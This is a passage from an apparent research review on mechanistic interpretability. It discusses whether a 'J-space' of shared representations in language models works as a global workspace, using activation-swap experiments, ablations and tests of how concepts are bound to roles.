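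Another difference is that Gurnee and colleagues do not show that separate specialised modules feed the J-space. Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that these form one unified stream with shared mechanisms for entry and use. They also note that the modular picture may be too simple even for brains. A test could start with the neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning. If the J-space connects these domains, blocking its contents should disrupt tasks that need two of them more than tasks that need one.

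### Relaying information or combining it

Removing a workspace shows that information flows through it, but not which parts do the computing. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a test to identify those parts and tried it on small networks built with a workspace. In their example, one module stores who holds each object, another stores where each person is, and the question is where the football is. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

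He and Wu take the first module's message from the second input and insert it into the original run. If the receiving module doesn't use the message, the answer is still "room". If the message already contains the final answer and the receiver only relays it, the answer becomes "kitchen". If the receiver combines the name "Bill" with its own information about where people are, the answer is "hospital".

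In He and Wu's main language model, which has 6.9 million parameters, the combined answer appeared in 97% of cases after the swap and 0.4% before it. The message worked by changing which fact the receiver looked up. When they kept the inserted message but restored the receiver's original search queries, the original output returned in all but one of 2,048 cases.

Other networks with a workspace behaved differently. Two models with the same architecture but different training data were both highly accurate and failed without the workspace, but one relayed answers and the other combined information. A third design barely used its workspace. In a fourth, which had a second route between modules, zeroing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by at most 22 out of 512. Inserting a message still changed 76 outputs to the combined answer in one trained copy and 134 in another, compared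 with 3 and 2 for random noise. Ablating a component can therefore cause only small losses, like those from removing broadcast heads, even when the model uses it.

He and Wu name the J-space as a natural next target but did not test it. They applied part of the protocol to an open model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, at a point where it generates a name and later looks it up in a table. The swap raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

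The France experiment rules out simple relaying in the cases where it works. The same inserted vector leads to "Beijing", "Chinese" or "Asia" depending on the question, so later parts of the model must combine the two. This shows integration by the parts that read from the J-space, but Shanahan's connective core would also need contents that depend on several specialised sources. The calculation above suggests that the J-space holds such contents, since 42 depends on both 21 and the multiplier, but Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what writes these results into it. The broadcast heads probably do not do the combining, because the researchers selected them for copying each vector unchanged.

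*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) reports a possible limit on integration. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts, so a workspace that represents the event must also record who did what. In three models, interventions in the workspace produced no causal evidence that it binds concepts to roles, although control interventions worked as expected. In two of the models, the same directions could steer the model's output about roles, but the model did not seem to use them to assign the roles. Binding may take place outside the J-space, or in a form that current lenses do not detect.

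### The residual stream as the hub

If the J-space is only a set of directions in the residual stream, the stream might seem a better candidate for the hub, because it is part of every circuit and no component has more connections.

The residual stream meets these criteria too easily. Removing it would remove the model's only path from input to output, so its necessity is not evidence of how the model organises its work. The stream also does not select or compute anything itself, and it is not a single shared place, because each token position has its own stream.

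The wiring results also show that MLP blocks respond about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions in the stream. If the whole stream were the hub, they should respond about equally to any direction. More than 90% of the stream's variance lies outside the J-space, so most of what it carries appears to be used by only particular components, or by none.

It is more useful to describe the residual stream as the medium and the J-space as a common format within it. Many components can read content in this format, and a few heads carry it between positions. On this view, the format could persist even if the components that use it changed. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across training runs than individual heads, which is consistent with this view, but they did not examine J-space directions. Comparing J-lens vectors and broadcast heads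 across several training runs of one open model would test the view directly.
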